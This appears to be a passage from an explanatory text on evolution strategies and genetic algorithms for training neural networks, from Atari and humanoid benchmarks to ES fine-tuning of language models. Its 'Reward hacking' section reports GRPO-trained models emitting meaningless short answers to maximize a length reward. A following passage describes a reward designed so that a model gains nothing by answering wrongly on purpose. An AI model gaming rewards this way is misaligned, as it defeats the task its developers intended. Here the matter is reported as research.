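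ES is therefore a very inefficient way to train a network when backpropagation can compute the gradient. In OpenAI's preliminary tests on MNIST, it was up to 1,000 times slower than backpropagation. It makes more sense in reinforcement learning, where other methods also have to estimate the gradient from noisy samples.

Zhang and colleagues reached 99% accuracy with ES alone, which they believed was a first for an evolutionary method. This took 50,000 perturbations per update on a smaller network with 28,938 weights. They scored each perturbed network on its own random selection of digits, which worked better than giving every network the same batch.

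### A preference for tolerant weights

The match with SGD holds when the perturbations are tiny. With larger ones, the average score of the cloud can differ considerably from the score at its centre, and ES maximizes the average. Suppose one set of weights scores 10, but only 30% of its perturbed versions keep that score and the rest score 0, so the average is 3. Another set scores 6 with or without perturbation. ES favors the second set, whereas a method that scores only the unperturbed weights would favor the first.

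Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this on simple two-variable landscapes in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*. One landscape was shaped like a doughnut, with high scores in a ring and zero in the hole. When $\sigma$ was 0.16, ES placed the centre of its cloud in the hole, because most of the cloud then lay on the ring. When $\sigma$ was 0.002, it stopped at the edge of the hole, as finite differences did. On other landscapes, a wide cloud let ES cross a gap or ignore small peaks, but also kept it from following a path that narrowed towards the best score.

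Lehman and colleagues then compared humanoid controllers trained by ES (with $\sigma = 0.02$), TRPO and a genetic algorithm. The controllers had about 167,000 weights each, and all had reached scores near 6,000. For ten controllers from each method, they made 1,000 random changes to the weights and compared the median score afterwards with the original score. The ES controllers kept significantly more of their performance than the others.

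ES resembles evolution in this respect, since natural selection can also favour genotypes that tolerate mutations over fitter but more fragile ones when mutation rates are high. However, tolerance to changes in the weights need not make a controller better at anything else. Lehman and colleagues leave open whether it also helps a controller cope with noise in the environment or with new opponents.

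### Random search with linear policies

*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) showed that the humanoid task requires neither a neural network nor a sophisticated training method. The earlier result had seemed impressive partly because the task was thought to need both. Mania, Guy and Recht used linear policies, which have no hidden units and compute each action as a weighted sum of the robot's sensor readings. They found the weights with basic random search, a method at least 50 years old that makes the same kind of mirrored comparison as ES.

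Their full method, Augmented Random Search (ARS), also divides each step by the standard deviation of the scores, rescales the sensor readings to a common range, and can ignore the directions that gave the poorest results. It does not need ranks or the more complicated update rule that OpenAI used. The table shows how many million simulator steps each method needed, on average, to reach a set score.

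| Task | ARS | ES | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.06 | 1.39 | 4.59 |
| Hopper | 2.00 | 31.6 | 4.56 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.59 | 2.88 | 5.00 |
| Walker2d | 8.14 | 37.9 | 4.81 |

ARS took about 16 hours of processor time to reach 6,000 points on the humanoid, compared with 240 for ES on the large cluster. Its best linear policy scored 11,600, the highest reported at the time.

Mania and colleagues took the results for the other methods from earlier papers, so conditions were not identical. They also removed the standard humanoid task's survival bonus during training and restored it for the final scores. The bonus gives 5 points for every step without a fall, so a humanoid that stands still for 1,000 steps earns nearly 5,000, and ARS tended to get stuck on standing still.

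ARS was also not always the best method. After ten million steps on HalfCheetah, it scored 5,024, while SAC, a newer reinforcement learning method, scored about 11,500. ARS's results also varied with the random seed. Over 100 seeds, it succeeded about 70% of the time on most tasks but only 20% on Walker2d. Mania and colleagues argue that the handful of runs researchers usually do is too few to rank such methods.

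The study weakens the humanoid experiment as evidence that evolution can train large networks, because the task did not need a large network. Van den Berg and Whiteson had similarly found that HyperNEAT's benchmarks needed only very simple patterns. The criticism applies equally to the deep reinforcement learning methods benchmarked on these tasks. It does not apply directly to the Atari games, where the network had to interpret pixels, but ES lost to A3C on slightly more of those games than it won.

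### Later work in reinforcement learning

*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) found that a very basic, older kind of evolution strategy could match or beat OpenAI's version, so the 2017 results did not depend on that version's close resemblance to gradient descent. The paper also found that evolution strategies did much better than traditional reinforcement learning on some Atari games but got stuck in poor solutions on others, and it suggested combining the two approaches.

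Much of the later work tried to fix particular weaknesses of ES. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (Majid, Francois-Lavet and colleagues, 2021) describes several examples. One version added novelty search to help ES escape dead ends when rewards are rare. Another reused each episode for several updates so that it needed less data. A third began with short episodes and gradually lengthened them. Guided ES concentrated its perturbations in directions suggested by an approximate gradient. Allen and colleagues reduced idle time by letting workers contribute results from perturbations of earlier weights.

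Reinforcement learning also improved, including at using many machines, which had been ES's main advantage. In systems such as IMPALA, many workers played and sent their experiences to a central learner, which computed the gradients. This still took far more communication than ES, but it made large-scale training practical. By the time of the 2021 survey, the reinforcement learning agent Agent57 had beaten the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari set, including Montezuma's Revenge.

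## Uber's 2017 genetic algorithm with four million weights

ES merges all its perturbed networks into one update that approximates a gradient, so its success left open whether more conventional evolution, in which separate candidates survive or die out, could train large networks. In December 2017 a group at Uber AI Labs that included Clune, Stanley and Joel Lehman tested this with a deliberately simple genetic algorithm (GA). In *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan et al., 2017), they evolved networks with over four million weights that played Atari games from pixels about as well, overall, as some well-known deep reinforcement learning methods. But purely random search also beat those methods on several games, which makes the result harder to interpret.

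### The algorithm

For Atari, the program worked as follows:

1. Create 1,000 networks with random weights.
2. Play one episode with each network and use the total score as its fitness.
3. Play 30 more episodes with each of the ten best, and keep the one with the highest average unchanged. This network is called the elite.
4. Make 1,000 children. For each, pick one of the 20 best networks at random and add a small random number to every weight.
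5. Return to step 2 with the elite and the children.

Choosing parents by a cut-off is called truncation selection. The 20th-best network has about 50 children on average, as many as the best one, and the 21st has none. Mutation changes a parent's weights $\theta$ to

$$\theta' = \theta + \sigma\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ contains one normally distributed random number per weight and $\sigma$ was 0.002. The extra episodes in step 3 guard against lucky scores. The algorithm had no crossover, no species and no estimate of a gradient.

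The GA ran slightly faster than ES because it did not have to average thousands of perturbations into an update and did not need virtual batch normalization to make its mutants behave differently enough from one another. A run on one game took about an hour on 720 processor cores, or four hours on a desktop computer with 48 cores and four GPUs.

### Storing a network as a list of seeds

Sending a thousand networks of this size between machines would be slow, so Such and colleagues stored each network as a record of its ancestry. The first number in the record is a random seed that produces the starting weights $\theta^0$. Each later seed $\tau_n$ produces one mutation:

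$$\theta^n = \theta^{n-1} + \sigma\varepsilon(\tau_n).$$

As in ES, the same seed always gives the same random numbers, so any machine can rebuild the network by repeating its mutations. To send a child to another machine, the program sends the parent's list of seeds with one more added at the end.

Four million weights of 4 bytes each take up 16 megabytes. A list of 400 seeds of 28 bits each takes up

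$$\frac{400 \times 28}{8} = 1{,}400 \text{ bytes},$$

which is about 11,000 times less. The length of the list depends on the number of generations and not on the size of the network. Such and colleagues report compression of between 8,000-fold and 50,000-fold for their final Atari networks. These figures leave out the large table of random numbers that the seeds point to, which every machine needs.

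The method cannot compress an arbitrary network. A list of 400 seeds contains 11,200 bits, so there are at most $2^{11{,}200}$ such lists, while four million 32-bit weights can take $2^{128{,}000{,}000}$ combinations of values. Almost none of those networks can be produced from a short list of seeds, and the GA's networks can only because the program generated them from seeds in the first place.

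The seed list also differs from the compressed encodings of HyperNEAT and the genomic bottleneck, which can capture regularities such as symmetry. Each seed only produces four million unrelated random numbers. Evolution still had to search over every weight separately, as with any direct encoding, so the 1,400 bytes do not mean the search was easy or the network's structure is simple.

### Thirteen Atari games

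Such and colleagues had enough computing power for 13 games. They chose five that ES had played well, four that it had played badly, and four more in alphabetical order. They compared the GA with published scores for ES, A3C and DQN. DQN is DeepMind's original Atari method, which learns to predict the future reward of each possible action. The table shows three games the GA won and three it lost. A forward pass is one calculation of a network's output, and a backward pass is one use of backpropagation.

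| | DQN | A3C | ES | Random search | GA | GA, longer run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game frames | 200 million | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion | 6 billion |
| Forward passes | 450 million | 250 million | 250 million | 250 million | 250 million | 1.5 billion |
| Backward passes | 400 million | 250 million | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 1,164 | 4,536 | 6,220 |
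| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 488 | 969 | 1,422 |
| Skiing | −13,062 | −10,911 | −15,443 | −7,679 | −6,502 | −5,541 |
| Atlantis | 279,987 | 911,091 | 1,267,410 | 26,371 | 76,273 | 129,167 |
| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,197 | 1,850 | 2,255 |
| Enduro | 729 | −82 | 95 | 36 | 60 | 80 |

Run for a billion frames, the GA had the best score on three of the 13 games. DQN and ES had the best on three each, and A3C on four. The GA beat each of the other three methods on six games. Its win over DQN on Gravitar was by 476 points to 473. When Such and colleagues ran the GA six times longer, its scores improved on every game and were still rising on most of them at the end.

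These comparisons are rough. Each GA score is the median of only five runs, and Such and colleagues call the results preliminary. DQN used a fifth as many frames as the GA, but far more computation per frame. A3C's published scores came from episodes that began at positions taken from human play, whereas the other methods were tested from the kind of start they had trained on. Such and colleagues also compared their GA with the original DQN rather than its improved successors because, they said, the GA was equally basic. On Skiing, though, the GA got the highest score they knew of for any algorithm.

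### Random search as a control

On Skiing and Venture, the GA passed DQN's final score in its first generation, before any selection. Such and colleagues therefore asked whether the GA was doing anything more than trying many random networks. They generated networks the same way as the GA's first generation, gave this random search about as many frames as the GA, and reported the best network it found.

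The GA outscored random search on all 13 games, and the difference was statistically significant on nine. Selection and mutation therefore contributed something. But random search beat DQN on three games, ES on three and A3C on six.

The best random networks did more than exploit a trivial trick. In Frostbite, the player jumps between rows of moving ice floes to build an igloo, and earns a large reward by entering it. One random network jumped down four rows and back up three times, completed the igloo in 17 actions and went straight inside. It then did the same on the next level. It scored 3,620 in one episode and a median of 3,170 over 200 test episodes with varied starts, so it had not merely memorized a lucky sequence of moves.

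Such and colleagues conclude that good solutions are unexpectedly dense around the initial weights, and that better ones are often close to the good ones. They capped episodes at 20,000 frames, so a billion frames is enough for at least 50,000 episodes, and a type of network that occurs once in 10,000 samples would almost certainly turn up. Good solutions could therefore be that rare and still count as dense. Even that density is remarkable in a space with four million dimensions, where one might expect useful networks to be too rare to find by chance.

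Part of the explanation may be that even a random network behaves consistently. It takes the same action whenever it sees the same screen, and similar actions on similar screens, whereas an agent that picks each action at random tends to dither. On Skiing, random actions score about −17,100, much worse than the −7,679 that random search over networks achieved.

The other reading is that the games, or the competing methods, were weak tests of the GA. Such and colleagues themselves suggest that some Atari games may be easy, and that the leading algorithms were for some reason failing at easy tasks. *Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games* (Wilson, Luga and colleagues, 2018) supports this view. The researchers evolved small programs instead of neural networks, and many were competitive with the best methods of the time. When they read the programs, they found simple but effective strategies.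 A game that a short program can play well does not need four million weights, so success on it is little evidence that evolution can make good use of so many.

### Later Atari scores

Later agents show how much room there was for improvement. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes MEME, a reinforcement learning agent, and gives its scores after a billion frames, the same number as in the GA's main runs. It also gives billion-frame scores for Agent57, which trained for 90 billion frames in total. The human scores are the standard reference values for these games.

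| Game | Human | GA (2017) | Agent57 | MEME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 4,335 | 4,536 | 980 | 526,240 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 969 | 478 | 2,860 |
| Skiing | −4,337 | −6,502 | −25,261 | −3,273 |
| Atlantis | 29,028 | 76,273 | 44,845 | 1,669,226 |
| Asterix | 8,503 | 1,850 | 2,778 | 769,804 |
| Enduro | 861 | 60 | 437 | 2,361 |

MEME beat the GA on all 13 of Uber's games, even when the GA had six billion frames. The GA's Frostbite score, one of its best results, was less than 1% of MEME's. The region around the initial weights contained networks that could build an igloo, but there is no evidence that it contained networks that could play at an expert level.

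The GA did surprisingly well against Agent57 at a billion frames, scoring higher on five of the 13 games. Agent57 needed much more training to perform strongly. *Agent57* (2020) reports a final Skiing score of −4,203, slightly better than the human reference score.

Skiing remained difficult even for some agents that excelled elsewhere. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports that MuZero, which learns a model of a game and uses it to plan, scored 631,379 on Frostbite but −29,968 on Skiing and 0.4 on Venture. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) gives Skiing scores of about −30,000 for both PPO and Dreamer, a newer agent that learns from experience simulated by its own model of the game. All three Skiing scores are worse than random play. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), Lintunen and Machado include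 Skiing and Venture in a set of ten games where progress has been slow because rewards are hard to find or hard to trace to the actions that earned them. All four agents they compared still struggled with the set after 200 million frames.

The GA's wins on these two games therefore reflect a weakness in several reinforcement learning methods. A GA uses only the total score of an episode, so it does not need to determine which action earned which reward. This helps when matching actions to rewards is the main difficulty, but the GA's poor results on Asterix and Enduro suggest that using only the total score is a disadvantage when frequent rewards could guide learning step by step.

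AI still has room to improve on Atari games, so they remain of some use as a test. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares agents with human world records instead of ordinary players. By its figures, Agent57's median score is about 44% of the record, and the later agent LBC's is about 65%. On 14 of the 16 games in *AtariBench* (2026), agents trained by reinforcement learning for a single game ranked above general-purpose models that interpret images.

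### Novelty search and the Image Hard Maze

Because the GA keeps a population of separate networks, Such and colleagues could combine it with novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley had developed for deceptive objectives. Novelty search ignores the reward and selects the networks whose behaviour differs most from anything seen before. The experimenter has to choose how to describe behaviour and how to measure the distance between two behaviours.

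In this experiment, a simulated robot had to find its way through a maze, and its behaviour $b$ was simply its position at the end of the episode. The novelty of a network was the average distance to the 25 most similar behaviours:

$$\text{novelty}(b) = \frac{1}{25}\sum_{i=1}^{25} d(b, b_i).$$

The program looked for these neighbours in the current population and in an archive, to which it added each new behaviour with a probability of 1%. If many robots stop in the same dead end, their novelty is close to zero. A robot that stops somewhere new scores well and becomes a parent, even if it is further from the goal. Once others reach the same place, it loses this advantage, and selection favours robots that stop elsewhere.

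The task, called the Image Hard Maze, gave the robot's network a bird's-eye picture of 84 × 84 pixels. The reward rose as the robot's straight-line distance to the goal fell, ignoring walls, so the most direct approach led into a trap. Novelty search found the goal with a population of 20,000 networks, each with over four million weights. The same GA got stuck in the trap when it selected for reward, as did DQN. A2C, a close relative of A3C, got stuck elsewhere.

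ES did worse than the reward-seeking GA. In eight of ten runs it stopped near an earlier trap, apparently because it could not get through a narrow corridor reliably. Such and colleagues attribute this to ES maximizing the average reward of its perturbed robots, which falls if most of them hit the walls, even if a few get through. A GA can keep those few and discard the rest.

The experiment shows that novelty search can work with large networks, but the maze was a favourable test for it. The robot's final position is an obvious measure of behaviour in a maze, and a search that keeps visiting new positions will eventually reach the goal if the maze is small enough. Deciding which differences in behaviour matter is much harder for a task like writing or mathematics. DQN and A2C used only their default exploration methods, and Such and colleagues acknowledge that better ones might have solved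 the maze.

### Humanoid walking

The GA was much less efficient at teaching the simulated humanoid to walk, although the network was far smaller than those for Atari. Such and colleagues used a population of 12,500, with 625 parents, and scored each network over five episodes. The GA needed about 1,500 generations to pass 6,000 points, whereas ES needed about 100. Overall, the GA took about 15 times longer and performed slightly worse.

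The factor of 15 matches the number of generations, and the gap in episodes was probably larger because the GA played 62,500 episodes per generation, compared with about 10,000 per update for ES. Such and colleagues could not explain the poor result, which surprised them because GAs had previously done well with walking robots.

Mania and colleagues later showed that the task does not need a large network. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) goes further and argues that the MuJoCo benchmarks seem to reward exploiting the simulator's approximations more than learning a reasonable way to walk.

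### Mutations adjusted to each weight

The GA changed every weight by the same typical amount, although some weights affect a network's behaviour far more than others. A change near the input can grow as it passes through many layers, and in a recurrent network it can grow at every time step. Mutations small enough for the sensitive weights hardly change the others. In the same month, Lehman, Chen and colleagues proposed adjusting each weight's mutation to that weight's sensitivity in *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients* (2017).

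Their program records a sample of the inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_I$ that the parent network receives during its evaluation. It then uses backpropagation to find how strongly each output $y_k$ responds to each weight $w_j$. In one version, the sensitivity of a weight is

$$s_j = \sqrt{\sum_k\left(\frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\left|\frac{\partial y_k(x_i)}{\partial w_j}\right|\right)^2},$$

and the program divides the random change to $w_j$ by $s_j$. Suppose that a network has one output and two weights, with sensitivities of 10 and 0.1. Adding 0.01 to each weight would change the output by 0.1 and 0.001 respectively. After the division, the weights change by 0.001 and 0.1, and each changes the output by 0.01.

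Backpropagation normally computes how the weights affect the error. Here it computes only how they affect the outputs. This identifies which changes would be drastic, but selection still has to find the improvements. The task does not need to be differentiable.

Lehman and colleagues compared these mutations with ordinary ones on several tasks:

- A recurrent network with about 1,300 weights had to read four bits one at a time and report their parity. Two versions of safe mutation succeeded in all 20 runs, and ordinary mutation in 17.
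- Networks with 32, 64 and 101 layers, the largest with about a million weights, had to guide a robot through a maze. A cheaper version of the method, which adds up the gradients without taking absolute values, succeeded significantly more often than ordinary mutation at every depth.
- A network with 20,573 weights had to find its way through a three-dimensional maze from first-person images. Both versions of safe mutation tested there succeeded significantly more often than ordinary mutation.

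A much smaller network with 16 layers could also solve the maze in the second experiment, so the experiment tested whether evolution could cope with depth rather than benefit from it. The improvement also came from backpropagation, so it supports combining the two methods rather than using evolution alone.

### Evolving a world model

The Atari networks were large but had a simple layout. In *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models*, Risi and Stanley (2019) tested whether a GA could evolve a system whose parts have different jobs. Their agent drove a car around randomly generated tracks, using 64 × 64 colour images. A vision network compressed each image to 32 numbers, a recurrent network served as a memory, and a small controller used the output of both to steer, accelerate and brake.

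David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber had designed this system and trained it in stages. They used gradient descent to teach the vision network to reconstruct images and the memory to predict what would come next, then evolved the controller's 867 weights with CMA-ES. Risi and Stanley evolved all three parts together, about 1.1 million weights in total, using a population of 200 and a fitness score based only on driving.

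Their best network averaged 903 points over 100 new tracks, compared with 906 for the original. A score of 900 counts as solving the task. The evolved network was less consistent, with a standard deviation of 72 compared with the original's 21. It had reached 888 after 1,000 generations and needed another 200, with smaller mutations and more test drives, to pass 900.

The evolved vision network also represented the images in a useful way, although nothing directly rewarded it for doing so. Risi and Stanley froze this network and trained a second one to reconstruct the track from its 32 numbers. This worked with the evolved network but not with a random one. When they left the vision and memory networks random and evolved only the controller, the car did not learn to drive.

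The need for an evolved memory is less clear. In another group's experiment, a version of the original system with a random memory scored 870, and DQN with a small modification had reached 893, so the methods' scores on this task did not differ by much. Risi and Stanley also did only three runs of each kind.

Evolution also had an advantage in handling binary values. Risi and Stanley replaced the 32 numbers with 32 binary values. Backpropagation has difficulty with these because a tiny change in a weight usually has no effect on them and occasionally flips one. The GA needed no special treatment for them, and the networks it evolved drove about as well as before.

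### Why the number of weights matters less than expected

Theory had long suggested that evolving millions of weights would be hopeless, because on simple test problems the progress that mutation and selection make per generation is inversely proportional to the number of weights. Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, offers an explanation for why genetic algorithms have done better in practice.

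He analyses a GA with one parent and several children, in which the best child replaces the parent if it is at least as good. Any small mutation has a part along the gradient of the error and a part at right angles to it. To a first approximation, only the part along the gradient changes the error, so selection can act only on that part. On average, the GA therefore follows the gradient without calculating it. This qualifies the contrast that Such and colleagues drew between their GA and gradient-based methods, at least when mutations are small. Larger mutations can still jump across a gap that a gradient method would not cross.

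The part at right angles is noise, and it slows the search because the error surface curves upwards in some of those directions. If $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_N$ are the curvatures along the $N$ main directions of the surface, then one step of gradient descent reduces the error about as much as

$$S = 2\pi\,\frac{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \ldots + \lambda_N}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

generations of a GA with one child per generation. If all the curvatures are equal, $S = 2\pi N$, which is about 25 million for four million weights. But in neural networks a few directions usually curve sharply and most are nearly flat. Whitelam cites measurements in which the $k$th-largest curvature is proportional to $k^{-a}$, with $a$ between about 0.8 and 1.3. For four million weights, that would make $S$ about 630 at the lower value and about 25 at the higher one.

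Whitelam calls this a plausible scaling argument rather than a proof, because it assumes a fixed, bowl-shaped surface, which real networks may not have. His test on a neural network used only 241 weights and examined the link with gradient descent, not the effect of size. The theory also requires the error to change smoothly, but an Atari score can jump when a weight changes slightly.

His analysis also shows that increasing the population brings diminishing returns. With 1,000 children instead of one, the GA advances only about eight times as far per generation, so a large population saves time only if many processors can test its members in parallel.

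### Genetic algorithms on larger networks

GAs have since trained networks with tens of millions of weights, according to *Benchmark control problems in nonequilibrium statistical mechanics* (2025), which uses a method inspired by the 2017 Atari work. It notes that GAs need many evaluations and recommends gradient-based methods wherever reliable gradients are available.

In *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) applied a GA to language models with about two billion weights. They began with ten copies of Google's Gemma 2 that gradient descent had fine-tuned for different subjects. The GA changed only each model's LoRA weights, a comparatively small set of added numbers that adjusts a model while its original weights stay fixed.

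Unlike Uber's GA, this one used crossover. Each child's weights were an average of its parents' weights in proportion to their fitness, so parents with fitness of 0.6 and 0.4 contributed 60% and 40%. Mutation then added random noise to some of the weights. Using 200 examples per task to measure fitness, the method improved on the best starting model by up to 54.8% across 12 sets of test questions. Another version also moved each model towards the best ones found and combined the answers of several models at the end. It outperformed an earlier method for merging models by 10.75% on average.

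Averaging two networks works here because all ten came from the same original model, so corresponding weights still have similar roles. NEAT needed serial numbers because it couldn't rely on this correspondence. Gradient descent had already given the starting models their knowledge of language and specialized skills, so the experiment shows that a GA can recombine and adjust existing abilities in a large model, but not that it could have produced those abilities from random weights. Uber's GA did start from random weights, but on a much smaller scale, with Atari.

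## Fine-tuning language models with evolution strategies

A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which developers use gradient descent to train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. They then fine-tune it for particular tasks, often with reinforcement learning. In September 2025, researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and their collaborators showed that ES could fine-tune every weight in models with up to eight billion weights. The latest version of that work, *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2026), used only 30 perturbed copies of the model per step, whereas earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more on networks with a few million weights at most.

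### Why billions of weights seemed too many

A theoretical analysis from 2019 found that the cost of exploring weights at random grows with the square of their number. The 2017 experiment on handwritten digits is discouraging too. The correlation between the ES estimate and the true gradient was only 0.039 there, and the same square-root rule predicts far less for 30 directions and three billion weights:

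$$\sqrt{\frac{30}{3{,}000{,}000{,}000}} = 0.0001.$$

Most attempts to evolve language models had therefore changed only a small part of each model. Qiu and colleagues cite one study that evolved the 325 weights of a model's last layer and another that evolved up to 1,600 numbers in a small add-on. MeZO, a related method from 2023, perturbed all the weights of a language model, but Qiu and colleagues say it performed no better than existing methods.

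### Thirty copies per step

For each step of training, the program does the following:

1. Draw 30 random seeds. Each seed generates a set of random numbers $\varepsilon_n$, one per weight, and the program adds $0.001\,\varepsilon_n$ to the model's weights.
2. Have each perturbed model answer the training questions, and record its average reward $R_n$.
3. Standardize the rewards by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, which gives $z_n$.
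4. Regenerate the random numbers from the seeds and update the central weights:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\alpha}{30}\sum_{n=1}^{30} z_n\,\varepsilon_n, \qquad \alpha = 0.0005.$$

Standardizing the rewards keeps the steps the same size even as the model improves. Rewards of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do rewards of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54.

The perturbed models use greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token, so any difference in reward comes from their weights. Language models normally pick tokens partly at random, and with 30 copies this randomness could easily hide the small differences between them.

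Like OpenAI's and Uber's programs in 2017, this one stores only the seeds. It also perturbs the model one layer at a time, so it needs extra memory for only one layer. After the test, it regenerates the same random numbers and subtracts them. Backpropagation needs much more memory because it stores gradients and intermediate results. Qiu and colleagues left out OpenAI's other refinements, including mirrored pairs and ranks, to show that the basic method was enough.

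### Countdown and other tasks

The main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine a few numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. ES trained the model on 200 puzzles for 500 steps, and the final test used 2,000 new ones.

Qiu and colleagues compared ES with PPO and with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning method for language models. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and uses backpropagation to make the tokens of the better answers more likely. Dr.GRPO is a variant with less normalization. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles solved. All methods generated the same number of answers during training.

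| Model | Before | PPO | Best GRPO or Dr.GRPO run | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 35.3 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

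ES did best on all seven models using the same settings for each, but the size of its lead depends on how well the other methods were run. In the first version of the paper, the best reinforcement learning run on the 3-billion-weight Qwen model reached 32.5%. Improving the GRPO implementation and adding Dr.GRPO raised that to 43.8%. On the smallest model, reinforcement learning at first reached at most 0.5%, and Qiu and colleagues concluded that ES could teach reasoning to a model too weak for the other methods. In the newer runs, reinforcement learning came within a point of ES on that model.

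Six of the seven models also started at 10% or less, so some of the gain may come from learning what kind of response the task calls for. In an example from late in training, the model tried combinations and checked them, but its arithmetic was still unreliable. It had to make 17 from 49, 41 and 73. It tried 49 + 41 − 73, which is correct, but calculated the result as 7 and moved on. After several more attempts, it found 49 − (73 − 41) and checked the result.

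Later comparisons disagree about which method is better. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same ES program to train two small models on Countdown and three sets of maths problems. GRPO won seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by three or four points. On Countdown with the smallest Llama model, however, it reached 37.6% and ES only 15.2%. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, got the opposite result with a newer Qwen model that has four billion weights:

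| Task | Before | GRPO | ES, 100 steps | ES, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Maths problems | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a text | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

ES added 58 points on Countdown but only 4 on the reading task, where the model was already good. These studies suggest that ES is roughly as good as GRPO when the model gives one answer per question, and that differences in implementation can matter more than the choice between the two methods.

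Qiu and colleagues also report that ES was competitive with three published reinforcement learning models on maths problems. ES raised a model's success rate on 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles from 2% to about two thirds.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the score in a way that defeats its purpose. To test for it, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Qwen model to give short answers. If $y$ is the model's answer and $s$ is the shortest correct one, the reward was

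$$R = -\left|\,\text{length}(y) - \text{length}(s)\,\right|.$$

For "Name one primary color", the shortest correct answer was "Red". Any three characters would earn the full reward, including three meaningless symbols.

GRPO sometimes produced such nonsense unless it also received a large enough penalty for departing from the original model. ES never did, even without the penalty. Its highest-scoring setting averaged 0.919 out of 1, compared with 0.911 for the best GRPO setting. The ES model also stayed closer to the original. Its KL divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of its answers had shifted, was 0.81, compared with 1.59 for GRPO.

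Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES resists reward hacking because it maximizes the average reward of many perturbed models, and a trick that works only for one exact set of weights raises this average very little. This is plausible, but ES would still reward a trick that survives small changes to the weights. The evidence is also limited to two training prompts, eight test prompts and four runs per setting.

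Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) also had to guard against this when using ES in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They asked a model a factual question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. Rewarding only agreement between the two responses would encourage the model to answer wrongly on purpose and then say it did not know. They therefore gave one point for a correct answer and another for accurately saying whether the model knew it, so deliberate mistakes brought no benefit.

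Park and colleagues measured self-knowledge by how well a model's claims to know an answer separated its right answers from its wrong ones, with zero meaning no better than chance. Training raised the score of a Qwen model with three billion weights from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above the 0.94 of OpenAI's much larger GPT 5.2, which had no such training. They chose ES because backpropagation cannot compute a gradient across separate conversations. But policy gradient methods can also learn from rewards they cannot differentiate, so they are another possible option for such goals.

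### Few effective dimensions

The main explanation for ES's success is that a pretrained model needs to change in only a few directions to get better at a task. Suppose the reward rises along one direction in weight space and is flat in all the others. The standardized reward $z_n$ then measures how far perturbation $n$ went in the useful direction. The average of $z_n\varepsilon_n$ over the 30 perturbations is about 1 in that direction, however many weights there are. In each of the other directions, the average is random, with a typical size of $1/\sqrt{30} \approx 0.18$.

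Each step therefore moves the model by about $\alpha$ in the useful direction and by about $0.18\alpha$ at random in every other direction. There are billions of other directions, so the random movements make up nearly all of the step, which is why its correlation with the gradient is so low. But they don't hurt performance on the task if the reward is flat in those directions. If the reward depends equally on $r$ directions, the useful movement in each is $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$, so the population has to be large compared with $r$ rather than with the number of weights.

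Hoy and colleagues worked out how far the random movements should carry the model. For a model with $d$ weights, the expected squared distance from the starting point after $T$ steps with a population of $N$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\theta_T - \theta_0\rVert^2\right] = \frac{\alpha^2 T d}{N}.$$

They trained their four-billion-weight model on four tasks in turn, for 100 steps each, with $N = 30$ and $\alpha = 0.00075$. Putting these values into the formula gives distances very close to the ones they measured:

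| Steps so far | Distance predicted for ES | Distance measured for ES | Distance measured for GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| 300 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| 400 | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

A formula that assumes pure chance thus accounts for almost all the movement. The part of a step that follows the reward can average no more than $\alpha$ in length. Over the first 100 steps, these parts add up to at most 0.075, less than a thousandth of the total distance, yet accuracy on Countdown rose from 20.5% to over 70%.

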